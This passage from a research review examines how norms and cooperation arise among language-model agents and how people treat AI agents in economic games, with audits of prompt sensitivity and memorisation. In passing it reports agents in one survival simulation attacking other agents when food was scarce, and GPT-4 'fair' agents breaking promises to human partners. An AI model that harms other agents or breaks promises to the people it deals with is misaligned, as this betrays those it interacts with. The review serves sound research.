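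Neither kind of agent can stand in for people. Reinforcement-learning agents have no language or culture, and Ashery and colleagues state that they do not treat language models as proxies for human participants. Language-model agents are more realistic only in that companies already deploy them. For a mixed population, such a simulation can reasonably suggest how the AI members will treat one another, but not how people will treat them.

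A simulation in which no norm arises needs to be interpreted as carefully as one in which a norm does. Köster and colleagues' agents would all have gained by avoiding the poison, but they never learned to avoid it without a taboo. When a norm does not arise among learning agents, then, the payoffs may support it but the algorithm may have been unable to find it. The calculation in the previous section can help to distinguish such a norm from one the payoffs do not support. Among language models, a norm may fail to arise only because a small model misunderstood the game, which is why Ashery and colleagues questioned their models beforehand.

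Investigators using reinforcement-learning agents should list everything built into the simulation, above all any reward for punishing. Language-model agents should run on the same model as the AI product that the claim is about. Most of the detailed results here come from models released between 2023 and 2025, which their developers have since replaced. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) concludes from the work so far that language models do reach shared conventions, but that the outcome depends on the model in ways that are hard to predict. Two of the 12 models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) formed no convention. An update to the model is therefore a good reason to rerun the simulation.

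## Checking that a simulated norm is real

Agents in a simulation can behave alike even if they have little influence on one another. They may all favour whichever option comes first in the prompt, or they may recognise a famous experiment and reproduce its published result. Investigators can look for such errors by rerunning the simulation with one feature changed at a time.

Raad Bin Tareaf built a set of checks of this kind, called SILICA, and describes it in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. In August 2026 Bin Tareaf applied it to twelve open-weight models, whose trained networks are published for anyone to run. The audit took 9,115 runs and used five games with published human results: the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, a set of bargaining games, a game in which players try to anticipate what number another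 player will request, and the naming game. Bin Tareaf asked whether the agents behave as people do, whether a finding survives changes that leave the rules the same, whether agents respond to altered payoffs or repeat a remembered script, and how strong a claim the answers support.

### Comparing the whole course of play with human data

In the audit's public goods game, four players each receive 20 points in each of ten rounds, and every point put in the pot returns 0.4 points to each player. People typically contribute about half their points at first and about 15 per cent by the end. The audit counted a model as matching the human figure only if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lay within 10 percentage points of zero. This is stricter than requiring only that no significant difference be found, which can happen just because the sample is small.

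First-round contributions matched those of human players for eight of the eleven models with enough runs, but final-round contributions matched for none. Seven models contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same, and one contributed less. A simple program that cooperates conditionally came much closer to human play, with its contributions falling from 48 to 7 per cent of its points. An investigator who compared only the first round would have wrongly concluded that most of these models play as people do.

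Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found the same pattern in one family of open-weight models, Qwen 2.5, under 360 combinations of settings. In repeated play, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' rose slightly on average at every model size. Yet the largest model could cooperate conditionally. When Teo told it the others' average contribution, it gave about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more for each extra token in that average, roughly as people do.

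One possible reason is that a group of copies of a single model includes no free-riders. In the earlier example, the contributions of three conditional cooperators collapsed only because a fourth player gave nothing. Cooperation among identical agents may therefore be steady only because none of them free-rides, and it could collapse if one did.

A mismatch with human data matters when agents stand in for people, but it does not count against a claim about how AI agents treat one another, which may be what an investigator cares about. The human figures also come from a narrow group, mostly university participants in Europe, North America and Israel.

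### Changing the presentation but not the game

Bin Tareaf tested prompt changes that give the agents no new information about the game, such as listing the two actions in the opposite order or putting an agent's character description in a table instead of a sentence. These changes significantly altered behaviour in only 8 of 71 comparisons, but some of the effects were large. Swapping the order of the actions lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in the model Qwen3-14B and by 40 points in Llama 3.1. Putting the character description in a table reduced the share of runs in which the model Phi-3 formed a convention from 90 per cent to zero.

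Changes to a prompt's content, such as giving agents a self-interested character or using moral language, altered behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons. This is less worrying because agents have some reason to respond to such changes. But the changes can still overturn a negative result. Llama 3.1 agents never formed a convention under the standard prompt but always did when given self-interested characters.

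Commercial models are also sensitive to how instructions are formatted. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents the same instruction to be strategic and maximise their payoff, written as prose, a bulleted list or a table. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 agents given the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those given the prose. Changing the format moved cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 1 in DeepSeek V3.2, so a test on DeepSeek alone would have missed the effect.

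Another useful check is to multiply every payoff by the same number, which leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that larger payoffs moved Claude, Grok, Qwen and Gemini models further from the standard strategies of game theory, while GPT changed less. Two populations can also cooperate at the same rate while following different rules, so investigators should compare the sequence of moves as well as the average.

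### Whether interaction produced the agreement

Listing order is especially likely to distort studies of conventions, because the options are equally good. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash in a one-round game against an unseen opponent. When both options offered the same prizes, each model picked the first one listed in at least 348 of 360 replies. Each option was listed first half the time, so the models chose each about 50 per cent of the time overall, which could have been mistaken for random choice. When one option's top prize was four times the other's, the models chose the option with the larger prize at least 95 per cent of the time.

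Two agents that both pick the first name on identical lists agree at their first meeting without having learned anything from each other. Bin Tareaf found this problem in the naming game. Six models reached a convention after 50 encounters, the earliest point at which the program could detect one. In the five whose records survived, both agents chose the first name on the list in each of the first 20 encounters. Bin Tareaf at first concluded that the models were retrieving a convention without any negotiation.

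But every agent had seen the ten names in the same order, and the program replaced any unreadable reply with the first name. Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own random order and replaced unreadable replies with a random name. Seven of the eight models tested still reached a convention in every run, but took about 1.5 to 2.5 times as long. The eighth reached one in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long. The delay shows that the shared order had hidden some real negotiation. The models also still settled on the same name as before, which means that much of the apparent agreement had come from a preference the agents shared from the start.

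Each agent needs to see the list of names in its own order. If the investigator shuffles the list once per run and shows every agent the same order, agents can still agree on the first name, and different runs will end on different names. The result will look like a convention that depends on the history of the run, even though only the shuffle determined it. Ashery and colleagues avoided the problem by randomising the order in their prompts.

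The effect of population size also needs checking. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that the size above which identical agents always settle on the same word ranged from two to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words. When the choice was between "her" and "his", populations of two models settled on "her" and populations of two others settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences. A simulation of 24 agents may therefore be a poor predictor of how 24,000 deployed agents will behave.

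Even a stable agreement may not depend on how agents treat one another. *In Search of Machine Normativity* proposes removing the means by which agents reward or penalise each other, then seeing whether the behaviour persists. If it does, and such rewards or penalties did not sustain it earlier in that population, the paper does not count it as a norm. Its example is an experiment in which a language model often abandoned a correct answer after reading that several other participants had all given the same wrong one. The "participants" were lines of text that could not react to the model, so its tendency to conform must have come from training.

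The paper adds a requirement that repeated runs be able to reach different outcomes. In a simulation it cites, pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and punish price cuts, but they settled on different prices in different runs. High-speed trading does not meet the requirement, because firms always race towards the fastest speed that technology allows. The requirement suits conventions better than cooperative norms. If every run ends in cooperation, the rules or the models may have determined the result, but the cooperation is just as useful. It is likely to change, however, if the rules or the models change.

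### Altering the payoffs

An agent that has memorised an experiment's usual result can look as if it is responding to incentives. Researchers can tell the difference by changing the payoffs so that the familiar behaviour no longer benefits the agent. Bin Tareaf did this in the ultimatum game with 100 points to divide. Normally a responder who rejects an offer gets nothing, yet people tend to reject offers below about a third of the total. Bin Tareaf instead gave responders 40 points for rejecting, so they should have rejected an offer of 37 and accepted one of 45.

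Only offers between 30 and 40 can distinguish the two explanations, because both predict rejection below that range and acceptance above it. In the original design, the same model made the offers and answered them, and seven of nine models never faced an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore presented every model with the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, twenty times each.

Of the twelve models, only R1-Distill switched from rejecting to accepting offers where the payoffs required. It was also the only one trained to reason at length. Two others moved part of the way, and two moved in the wrong direction. Qwen3-32B began accepting offers at about 30, the human threshold, and so lost 3 points whenever it accepted 37. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, including offers of 10 when rejecting would have earned it 40. Two models rejected almost every offer even when rejecting earned them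 nothing. Their high average rejection rate in the altered game would have made them look responsive to incentives, so investigators need to see the response to each offer.

A similar change to the prisoner's dilemma made cooperation the better choice in every round. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. Defecting in the final round is a well-known pattern in the ordinary game, but in this version it only lost the model points.

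### The dispute over memorised experiments

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, questioned whether the models in Ashery and colleagues' naming game had formed a convention themselves. They argued that the models had probably read about coordination games in training and might be reproducing what players usually do, which would produce the same record as forming a convention. They also objected that the program shortened an agent's list of names after a match, which made later matches on that name more likely and its spread trivial.

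To support the main objection, Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's instructions to 14 models, ten times each, and questioned them. Most models identified a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer predicted that play would settle on a single choice. Barrie and Törnberg doubted that disguising the names would stop models from recognizing the game. They wanted researchers to invent a game the models could not have seen, or to examine the models' internal workings, though they considered neither method a settled answer.

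Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that updating after a match is a standard part of the naming game. The puzzle is how pairs that have agreed on different names come to share one. Every model they questioned answered as if it were playing against a single opponent, and the textbook advice for that case is to keep a successful name for good. If all the agents had done this, pairs would have locked in different names and the population would not have agreed. The literature also doesn't specify which of several equivalent names should win. In one model's populations, the agents even abandoned an established name for another with no outside pressure, which a memorised rule to keep a successful name would not produce.

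The reply rules out the possibility that the agents were strictly following the textbook advice, but a weaker objection remains. Agents could learn from human writing to repeat what works and switch after failures, and a population following those two rules could still converge. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that a model might draw on such knowledge. They use "emergent" to mean that local encounters produce agreement across a population without central direction, which is compatible with agents using habits learned from human writing. Their results support this claim but do not show that the models invented the practice of coordinating.

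Memorisation is a greater threat to studies of cooperation, because much more has been written about how players behave in cooperation games. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025; latest version September 2026), an audit of 576 simulation studies, gave six frontier models the studies' instructions and asked what each study was testing. The models answered correctly in 65 per cent of all cases and in about 91 per cent of those involving public goods or shared resources. In a smaller pilot, an earlier generation of models were correct in 51 per cent of cases, which suggests that the problem grows as models improve.

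However, a model that recognises an experiment is not necessarily following its published result. In the SILICA audit, a model's ability to name the game did not predict any of its behaviour. Asking whether a model recognises the game can therefore give reason to suspect that it is following the published result, but changing the payoffs is a better test.

### Who decides what the agents care about

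*In Search of Machine Normativity* (November 2026) objects that experimenters usually tell agents what to want. It criticizes the naming game because rewarding agents for matching produces conventions, and the same criticism applies to cooperation games. Vallinder and Hughes, for instance, told agents in their donor game to finish with as many units as possible, so the payoffs largely determine the outcomes. Such experiments show that language models can sustain a norm, but not which norms they would form without an assigned goal.

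Experiments with people also specify payoffs, but researchers know a lot about what people want outside the laboratory and much less about what AI agents want. In the paper's example, a firm tells its purchasing agent to "get a good deal", but the agent's training also inclines it to be helpful to the supplier's agent, and there is no score to determine which matters more.

The objection applies only partly to studies that hide the payoffs. The fishing agents in Gupta and colleagues' study had to work out the payoffs themselves, but the experimenters still set the stakes through the risk of starvation and the agents' initial attitudes.

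Other researchers have told agents less about what is at stake. One group told GPT-4o agents that a bar existed, without saying that they wanted to go there, and some agents left when it was crowded "for the collective good". However, the prompt named the El Farol Bar, the setting of a textbook problem about crowding. Shortening the name to "Bar" did not change the result, but the model could still have recognised the problem from its structure. In another simulation, agents were told only that they would die if their energy ran out. Many then refused tasks that meant crossing a lethal area, and when food was very scarce, the strongest models often attacked other agents. The models may have learned to treat death as bad from human writing, so it is unclear here too where the stake came from.

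Removing stated payoffs makes the result depend less on the experimenter and more on the model's training data. *In Search of Machine Normativity* suggests running matched versions with and without explicit payoffs, and comparing a model before and after its developers trained it to be helpful. A simulation meant to predict how a particular system will behave should give its agents the same goals the real agents will have, including an explicit score if they will work to one.

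A study of whether a behaviour arises is flawed if it tells the agents to behave that way. *The PIMMUR Principles* reran a simulation of fake news whose prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the story fell from 56 to 33 per cent. But one of the five results the paper reproduced, on how social networks grow, held up under a more realistic design.

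### Matching the claim to the checks

Bin Tareaf grades claims, not models. A claim is exploratory if it holds in at least one model under standard conditions. It is robust if it also survives most changes to the set-up in at least three model families and altered payoffs do not reverse it. To be transferable to people, it must also match the human data and arise in a similar way. Only the finding that conventions form was robust. Everything else was exploratory, including all the results on cooperation, and nothing was transferable. (Bin Tareaf had published the margins for matching human data before the first run, but added this grading later.)

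For a claim that a norm arose among language-model agents, these checks cover the main errors:

| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Delete any instruction to behave in the way under study | Agents obeyed the prompt |
| Give each agent its own order of options | Agents agreed on whatever came first |
| Rewrite the prompt without changing its meaning | The result depended on layout or wording |
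| Make the familiar behaviour unprofitable | Agents repeated a published result |
| Remove agents' power to reward or penalise one another | Agents would have behaved this way anyway |
| Repeat the runs at several population sizes | One run, or one size, gave a misleading outcome |
| Compare every round with human data, if the claim is about people | Only the opening resembled human play |
| Repeat with the model that the claim concerns | The result belonged to a different model |

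The last check limits what the SILICA results can support. All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and their average rates of cooperation ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The audit is good evidence that these errors happen and that a result from one model does not establish how language-model agents behave in general. It cannot show how often a frontier model would cooperate, or that such a model would fail to follow altered payoffs.

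Behavior can't be extrapolated from model size either. In the Qwen3 family, final contributions to the public good fell with size, with the two smallest models giving everything and the largest giving nothing, while in the Qwen2.5 family they rose with size. Teo's models did not play the last round of the public goods game differently even when told about it, whereas frontier models in another benchmark that Teo cites do defect in the last round. R1-Distill's success suggests that models trained to reason may follow altered payoffs better, but R1-Distill is only one small model.

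Foster, and separately Ye and colleagues, found that presentation has large effects in commercial models. A claim about a current frontier model therefore needs its own checks, but these need not take long. The test with reordered lists that overturned Bin Tareaf's first conclusion took a few hours of computing.

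## Running experiments with people and AI agents in one group

Researchers have to run experiments with people to find out how people will treat AI agents. Many such experiments find a machine penalty, in which people cooperate less with machines than with other people. Distrust does not seem to be the main cause. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites one-round games from 2021 in which people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human, yet cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (2019) reviews earlier brain-imaging studies, which suggest that people also put less effort into working out a machine's intentions and feel less emotion when dealing with one.

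Other experiments find no penalty. Much of the disagreement comes from how experimenters set up the game, including who receives the machine's winnings, what people can see and how the machine behaves. An experiment that tests a claim about a particular mixed population should match that population in these respects.

### Separating the label from the behaviour

People might cooperate less with a machine because they are reluctant to cooperate with machines, or because the machine plays in a way that would discourage anyone. These causes are hard to tell apart in a repeated game, where one odd move can start a decline in cooperation. Researchers usually separate them by keeping the partner's behaviour the same and changing only what participants believe about the partner.

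*Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly 2,000 people played a 20-round public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6. Every group consisted of four people, but the experimenters told some groups that each member's three partners were machines. In the basic version, these participants contributed between 2.4 and 4.0 tokens less per round than those who knew their partners were human. Because no machines took part, their play cannot explain the gap. The gap includes a knock-on effect, however, since everyone in such a group held the same false belief and could respond to the others' lower contributions.

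This method requires deception, and some participants see through it. In Mutzner and colleagues' experiment, 44 of 236 participants said they had doubted the description of their group. Experimenters can avoid deception by using a real AI agent and telling participants so, but a difference in cooperation may then come from the agent's behaviour as well as its label. That is acceptable if the claim is about one particular agent, since anyone who deploys it will get the effects of both.

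### Who receives the machine's winnings

In the donation game, a player who helps a machine whose winnings nobody receives gives up money without benefiting anyone. Someone who refuses may still be willing to cooperate when a person benefits.

Most experimenters have left this open. Of the 160 earlier experiments that von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) reviewed in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, 132 told participants nothing about what happened to the machine's winnings. To find out how much this matters, they recruited 1,198 people, 899 of whom made decisions. Each of these made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money with a partner, one of which was better for the person choosing. This is how often people chose the less selfish option:

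| Partner | Less selfish choices |
|---|---|
| A person | 30% |
| A machine whose winnings go to an uninvolved person | 24% |
| A machine whose winnings go to its programmer | 24% |
| A machine, with no information about its winnings | 14% |
| A machine that keeps its winnings | 13% |
| A machine whose winnings go to nobody | 9% |

In one version of the game, the partner moved first and could be kind or unkind. After a kind move, people gave more weight to a human partner's payoff, and they did the same for a machine if a person would receive its winnings. If nobody would receive the winnings, or if people had no information about who would, a kind move by the machine made no difference. Conditional cooperation with a machine may therefore depend on whether a person receives its winnings.

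People who aren't told who receives a machine's winnings also seem to believe what suits them. Among these participants, 42 per cent said afterwards that nobody had received the winnings. When von Schenk and colleagues showed the same instructions to 150 people who had no decisions to make, only 18 per cent thought so.

An experimenter should therefore say who receives the winnings, and choose the recipient who would get them in the real setting. For a commercial AI agent, this is usually a company or its customer. A smaller penalty remained when a human received the winnings, so the choice of recipient does not explain all of it. The experiment involved only single encounters between two parties, and the effect could be larger or smaller in a group that lasts.

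### What people can see

In many real groups, people see how the group is doing but not who did what. Mutzner and colleagues reproduced this in the four-player game described at the start by showing participants only the group's total after each of ten rounds. They told some groups that the computer player was an AI and others that it was human. The computer player contributed everything, contributed nothing or matched the group's previous average. Average contributions started at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to about 30 to 40 under both labels.

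The label had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.74). That alone would be weak evidence that labels do not matter. If an experiment estimated that an AI label lowers contributions by 10 tokens, with a standard error of 8, the result would not be significant, but the true loss could easily be 20 tokens.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the effect is large enough to matter, and checks whether the data rule this out. The investigator first chooses the smallest effect that would matter. Mutzner and colleagues chose 5 tokens, or 5 per cent of what each player received per round. They then ran two one-sided tests, one for whether the AI label lowered contributions by at least 5 tokens and one for whether it raised them by at least 5. The investigator can call the two conditions equivalent only if the data rule out both possibilities.

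The estimated effect was a reduction of 0.40 tokens, with a standard error of 2.03. This is 4.60 tokens, or 2.27 standard errors, from the lower bound (p = 0.012), and 5.40 tokens, or 2.66 standard errors, from the upper bound (p = 0.004). The data therefore reject both. Equivalently, the 90 per cent confidence interval, from −3.75 to 2.95, lies entirely between −5 and 5. (The interval is 90 per cent because each of the two tests allows a 5 per cent chance of error.)

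The result is less secure than these figures make it look, because Mutzner and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses but not this test or its bounds. The same data would have failed the test with bounds of ±3 tokens. Investigators who choose bounds after seeing the data can always find some that the data will satisfy, so they should publish their bounds beforehand.

The 236 participants were not independent either, because they played in about 80 groups and people in the same group respond to the same totals. The statistical model allows for differences between participants but not between groups, so the standard error is probably too small. If the average contributions of people in the same group had a correlation above roughly 0.4, correcting for it would make the test fail.

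The model also controls for what the participant and the others contributed in the previous round. If an AI label lowered contributions early on and people then adjusted to one another, the model would attribute part of the decline to those earlier contributions. Based on the model's estimates, a label effect of 1 token per round would build up to about 1.6 tokens, so the data are still compatible with a total loss of about 6 tokens, slightly more than the chosen bound.

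Finally, the bots were simple programs, and groups contributed about the same whether the bot gave everything or nothing. A bot that gives everything instead of nothing raises the average contribution of a participant's three partners by 33 tokens, but participants gave only 0.14 tokens more for each extra token in that average. The direct effect on the next round would therefore be less than 5 tokens. Since people barely responded to the bot's contributions, it is unsurprising that they did not respond to its label.

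Mutzner and colleagues accept that the result may not hold when people can see what the AI agent contributes. The result is reasonable evidence that one AI member with no visible role does not greatly reduce cooperation among three people, but it is not evidence that people would treat an AI agent as an equal once they dealt with it directly.

### How the agent behaves

Fixed strategies make an experiment easy to interpret, but many AI agents can now talk, make promises and break them. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested such agents with 1,152 students in China. Each student played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each time. Before choosing, both players sent two messages.

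The partner was either another student or an agent based on the language model GPT-4. Some agents had instructions to be selfish. Others, which the paper calls cooperative or altruistic, aimed to help their partner. A third kind aimed to be fair, which meant balancing their own interests against the common interest but slightly favouring their own. No agent was told whether to cooperate or defect. Half the students knew whether their partner was human, and the main results come from that half.

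These students cooperated much less with selfish agents than with people, and about half a standard deviation less with altruistic agents than with people. Only the fair agents drew cooperation that did not differ significantly from that between humans (p = 0.3). Wang and colleagues conclude that fair agents overcame the machine penalty, but that conclusion calls for an equivalence test, because a non-significant difference does not show that two levels are the same. The estimated shortfall was 0.11 standard deviations. With 144 students in each condition, a rough 90 per cent interval runs from 0.30 below the human level to 0.08 above it, so a modest penalty is still possible.

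The failure of the altruistic agents is easier to interpret. They nearly always cooperated, so a student could defect against them without risk, just as defectors profit from unconditional helpers in the earlier calculations. The fair agents usually cooperated but sometimes broke a promise to do so, mainly to avoid being exploited or ending up with less than their partner. People cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke their promises. This correlation does not show that developers could improve cooperation by making agents less reliable, because the instructions changed both what the agents wrote and what they did. A further experiment would have to vary these separately.

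Anwar and Georgalos studied repeated play with the same partner. Their 234 participants played a prisoner's dilemma with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. Most knowingly played against GPT-5.2. Mutual cooperation earned each player 30 points, mutual defection earned each 17, and a player who defected against a cooperator earned 37. A player who defects therefore gains 7 points at once but can lose 13 in every later round, so cooperation can hold if the chance of another round is at least 7/20, or 35 per cent.

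The actual chance was far above this threshold, and the agent almost always began by cooperating. Even so, participants who could not talk to it cooperated in only 49 per cent of rounds. A single conversation before play raised this to 84 per cent, and talking before every round raised it to only 85 per cent. A few minutes of conversation apparently gave people a reason to expect cooperation that the payoffs alone had not given them.

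When people could talk, they showed no sign of a machine penalty. Participants who talked before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the agent than with another person. However, the human pairs played at a different university and had 40 seconds to talk, while those with an AI partner had 120. No human pairs played without talking, so the experiment cannot show whether conversation removed a penalty or there was none to begin with.

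The experiment also suggests that people can cooperate equally with humans and AI agents while using different strategies. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy with a human partner, at an estimated 40 per cent, but its estimated share with the AI agent was zero. The most common strategy with the agent was unconditional cooperation, at 40 per cent, compared with 15 per cent with humans. These estimates are uncertain because nearly everyone cooperated, leaving few defections to show how people would respond. If they are right, the norm with the AI agent may be more fragile, since unconditional cooperators would not punish an updated agent that began to defect. Participants who had threatened to punish defection carried out the threat only about half the time.

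Such an experiment should also use the same exact version of the language model throughout, as Anwar and Georgalos did. Otherwise people in later sessions may meet a different agent.

### Whether people apply the same norms to machines

Cooperation rates do not reveal whether people think they owe anything to a machine, or whether a machine owes anything to them. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, examined this in five studies with 7,917 people. Their main experiment had four roles, and bots could fill the first three:

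1. A Beneficiary starts with nothing.
2. A Helper decides whether to split some money equally with the Beneficiary.
3. A Punisher can give up a quarter of its own money to destroy half the money of a Helper who did not share.
4. A Trustor learns what the Helper or the Punisher did and decides how much money to send that player. The amount triples, and the recipient chooses how much to return.

Trustors said how much they would send in each case. The trust gained by sharing is the fraction of their money they would send to a Helper who shared, minus the fraction they would send to one who did not. The trust gained by punishing is calculated the same way.

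| | All human | Bot as Beneficiary | Bot as Helper | Bot as Punisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who shared as Helpers | 86% | 59% | – | – |
| Trust gained by sharing | 54 points | 36 points | 45 points | – |
| Punishers who punished a failure to share | 48% | 27% | 42% | – |
| Trust gained by punishing | 21 points | 5 points | 19 points | 19 points |

People punished selfish bots nearly as often as selfish humans, but were much less willing to punish someone for being selfish towards a bot. They seem to expect machines to follow the norm without giving machines its full protection. This partly answers Bicchieri's doubt about resenting a computer, because people can hold a machine to a rule whether or not resentment makes sense. They may also punish it to impress other people, since punishing a selfish bot earned them almost as much trust as punishing a selfish human. (The gap between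 42 and 48 per cent was not significant, but as before, this does not establish that the two rates are equal.)

In a mixed population, a norm of this kind could sustain cooperation among people, and from machines towards people, while leaving machines open to exploitation. That exploitation matters more when a machine represents an absent person, because cheating the machine then means cheating that person.

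### Measuring a norm apart from behaviour

People may share because they follow a norm, because they are generous, or because they want a good reputation. To distinguish these motives, researchers need to measure the two expectations in Bicchieri's definition separately from what people do.

The empirical expectation is simpler to measure. Wang and colleagues asked students to estimate how often the other students in their condition had cooperated, and paid a bonus of 10 yuan for a correct estimate. Students who had met fair agents gave the highest estimates, even though they had not cooperated more than students who had played only with humans. Two groups that behave alike can therefore hold different beliefs about a norm.

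The normative expectation is harder to measure, because people asked for their own moral opinion may give a flattering answer. In 2013, the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber proposed a method that avoids this. Participants read about an action, such as contributing 25 tokens out of 100, and rate how socially appropriate it is. They earn money only if their rating matches the most common one among the other participants, so they do best by reporting what they think others consider appropriate, rather than their own opinion. Tightly clustered ratings are evidence of a shared norm, while scattered ratings suggest there isn't one.

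Mutzner and colleagues collected ratings of this kind after their game. On a scale from 1 to 4, contributing nothing scored 1.3, contributing 50 tokens scored 3.2, and contributing 75 or 100 scored about 3.5, with no significant difference between labels. But the question was about contributions in general, so it could not have revealed a different standard for AI agents. To find one, experimenters would have to ask people to rate the same action twice, once when a person does it and once when an AI agent does, and vary who benefits.

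In the 2023 studies, Makovi and colleagues measured beliefs about the norm of sharing more directly. Participants said whether a Helper should share and guessed how many others would agree, and they were paid for accurate guesses. They underestimated the agreement. Those who perceived more agreement also rewarded sharing with more trust, by about 2.6 points for every 10 points of perceived agreement, after controlling for their own opinions and their guesses about how many Helpers actually share. However, the trust decisions in this study were hypothetical, and a correlation cannot show that the belief caused the trust.

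Two further studies directly changed the belief that Bicchieri's definition requires. In one, run about a year after the main experiment, Trustors learned that 93 per cent of participants in an earlier study thought Helpers in their situation should share. The trust that bots gained by sharing with people rose from 44 to 55 points, but the trust that people gained by sharing with bots did not change detectably. The other study compared Trustors who received a similar message with Trustors who received none. This time, trust in people who shared with bots was higher with the message (46 points) than without it (37 points), but trust in bots did not clearly differ.

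Information about a norm can probably change how people treat machines, but the evidence does not yet show when. The second comparison excluded the 22 per cent of informed participants who did not believe the message. Similar people could not be excluded from the uninformed group, which received no message, so the two groups were no longer fully comparable. Including everyone who was randomly assigned would avoid this problem, though the effect would probably be smaller.

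When researchers ask about norms after the game, people can adjust their answers to justify what they did, as von Schenk and colleagues' participants seem to have done when asked about the machine's winnings. Researchers can check for this by asking the same questions of people who have read the instructions but will not play.

### What people carry into later dealings

An AI agent may also affect how people treat one another after they stop interacting with it. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 4,171 people. Participants first played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner described as either a bot or a person. In fact, every first partner was a program that always cooperated, always defected, moved at random or played tit-for-tat. Participants then played ten rounds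 with a real person.

Participants who believed they had played with a bot cooperated less with the new person, whatever the first partner's strategy. Their odds of cooperating were 0.48 times those of the other participants in the first experiment and 0.74 times in the second. At those odds, someone who would otherwise cooperate 60 per cent of the time would cooperate about 42 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 53 per cent in the second.

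The second figure is more reliable. In the first experiment, people who had played with a bot were more likely to suspect that their human partner was also a bot. The experimenters had also paired people who had just had the same experience, which could have magnified its effects. In the second experiment, they paired people at random, and average suspicion no longer differed between those who had played with a bot and those who had not.

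The first partner's behavior also affected cooperation in the second game, by about as much for a bot as for a supposed human. In the second experiment, the odds of cooperation were initially 1.93 times as high after a tit-for-tat partner as after one who moved at random. Together, the effects of partner type and behavior imply that people were at first more cooperative after playing with a tit-for-tat bot than after an unpredictable human, but less cooperative than after a tit-for-tat human. The benefit of a tit-for-tat partner disappeared about halfway through the second game. A partner who always defected reduced later cooperation, an effect that took a few rounds to appear and then lasted.

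Harrell and Traeger attribute part of the harm to reduced empathy. People reported less empathy for a bot before play began, and adjusting for this moved the second experiment's ratio from 0.74 to 0.82. The researchers measured empathy but did not manipulate it, so something else could explain the connection. They also did not say who would receive the bot's winnings, and the carry-over might be weaker if people knew that a person would benefit.

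Mutzner and colleagues found no such carry-over. Their participants played a single prisoner's dilemma after the public goods game, and cooperated about as often whether the fourth player in the earlier game had been an "AI" or a "human". They had also played those ten rounds with two other people, so they may never have seen it as a game with a machine.

### Why the penalty appears in pairs but not under group totals

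Mutzner and colleagues suggest that their label had no effect because participants could not tell who had contributed what. The 2025 experiment by Makovi and colleagues shows that this cannot be the whole explanation. In its basic version, participants also saw only group totals, yet the penalty appeared when all three partners were supposed to be machines. The penalty persisted, at between 1.5 and 5.8 tokens, when participants could see each player's contribution. It was absent when participants believed that only one or two of their partners were machines, but that comparison was exploratory and covered only groups that saw totals.

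The number of human partners therefore seems to matter more than what people can see. One reason could be that people follow the usual norms when other people are present and relax them when they think they are alone with machines.

Another possible explanation is that participants assume nobody receives the machines' winnings. With a multiplier of 1.6, each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four players. Counting only the people's combined share, a token returns 1.2 tokens when the group includes one machine, 0.8 when it includes two and 0.4 when it includes three. Contributing to a pot shared with three machines would then waste most of the money. In Mutzner and colleagues' game, which had one machine and a multiplier of 1.5, the people's combined share was still 1.125 tokens.

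In a pair, all three explanations can apply at once. The person sees exactly what the machine does, nobody else is present, and often nobody receives the machine's winnings. This may be why the penalty appears so readily in pairs, at least when the person and the machine cannot talk.

An experiment with three conditions could separate the explanations. All participants would play the same public goods game in groups of four, with AI agents that follow the same fixed strategy. In each condition, the experimenter would compare agents labelled as AI with identical agents labelled as human:

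| Condition | If visibility matters | If winnings matter | If human company matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, individual contributions shown, a person receives its winnings | Penalty | No penalty | No penalty |
| Three agents, only totals shown, people receive their winnings | No penalty | No penalty | Penalty |
| Three agents, only totals shown, nobody receives their winnings | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty |

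Each explanation predicts a different pattern. If several are partly right, the sizes of the penalties would show which matters most. Testing intermediate shares of AI agents would require further experimental conditions.

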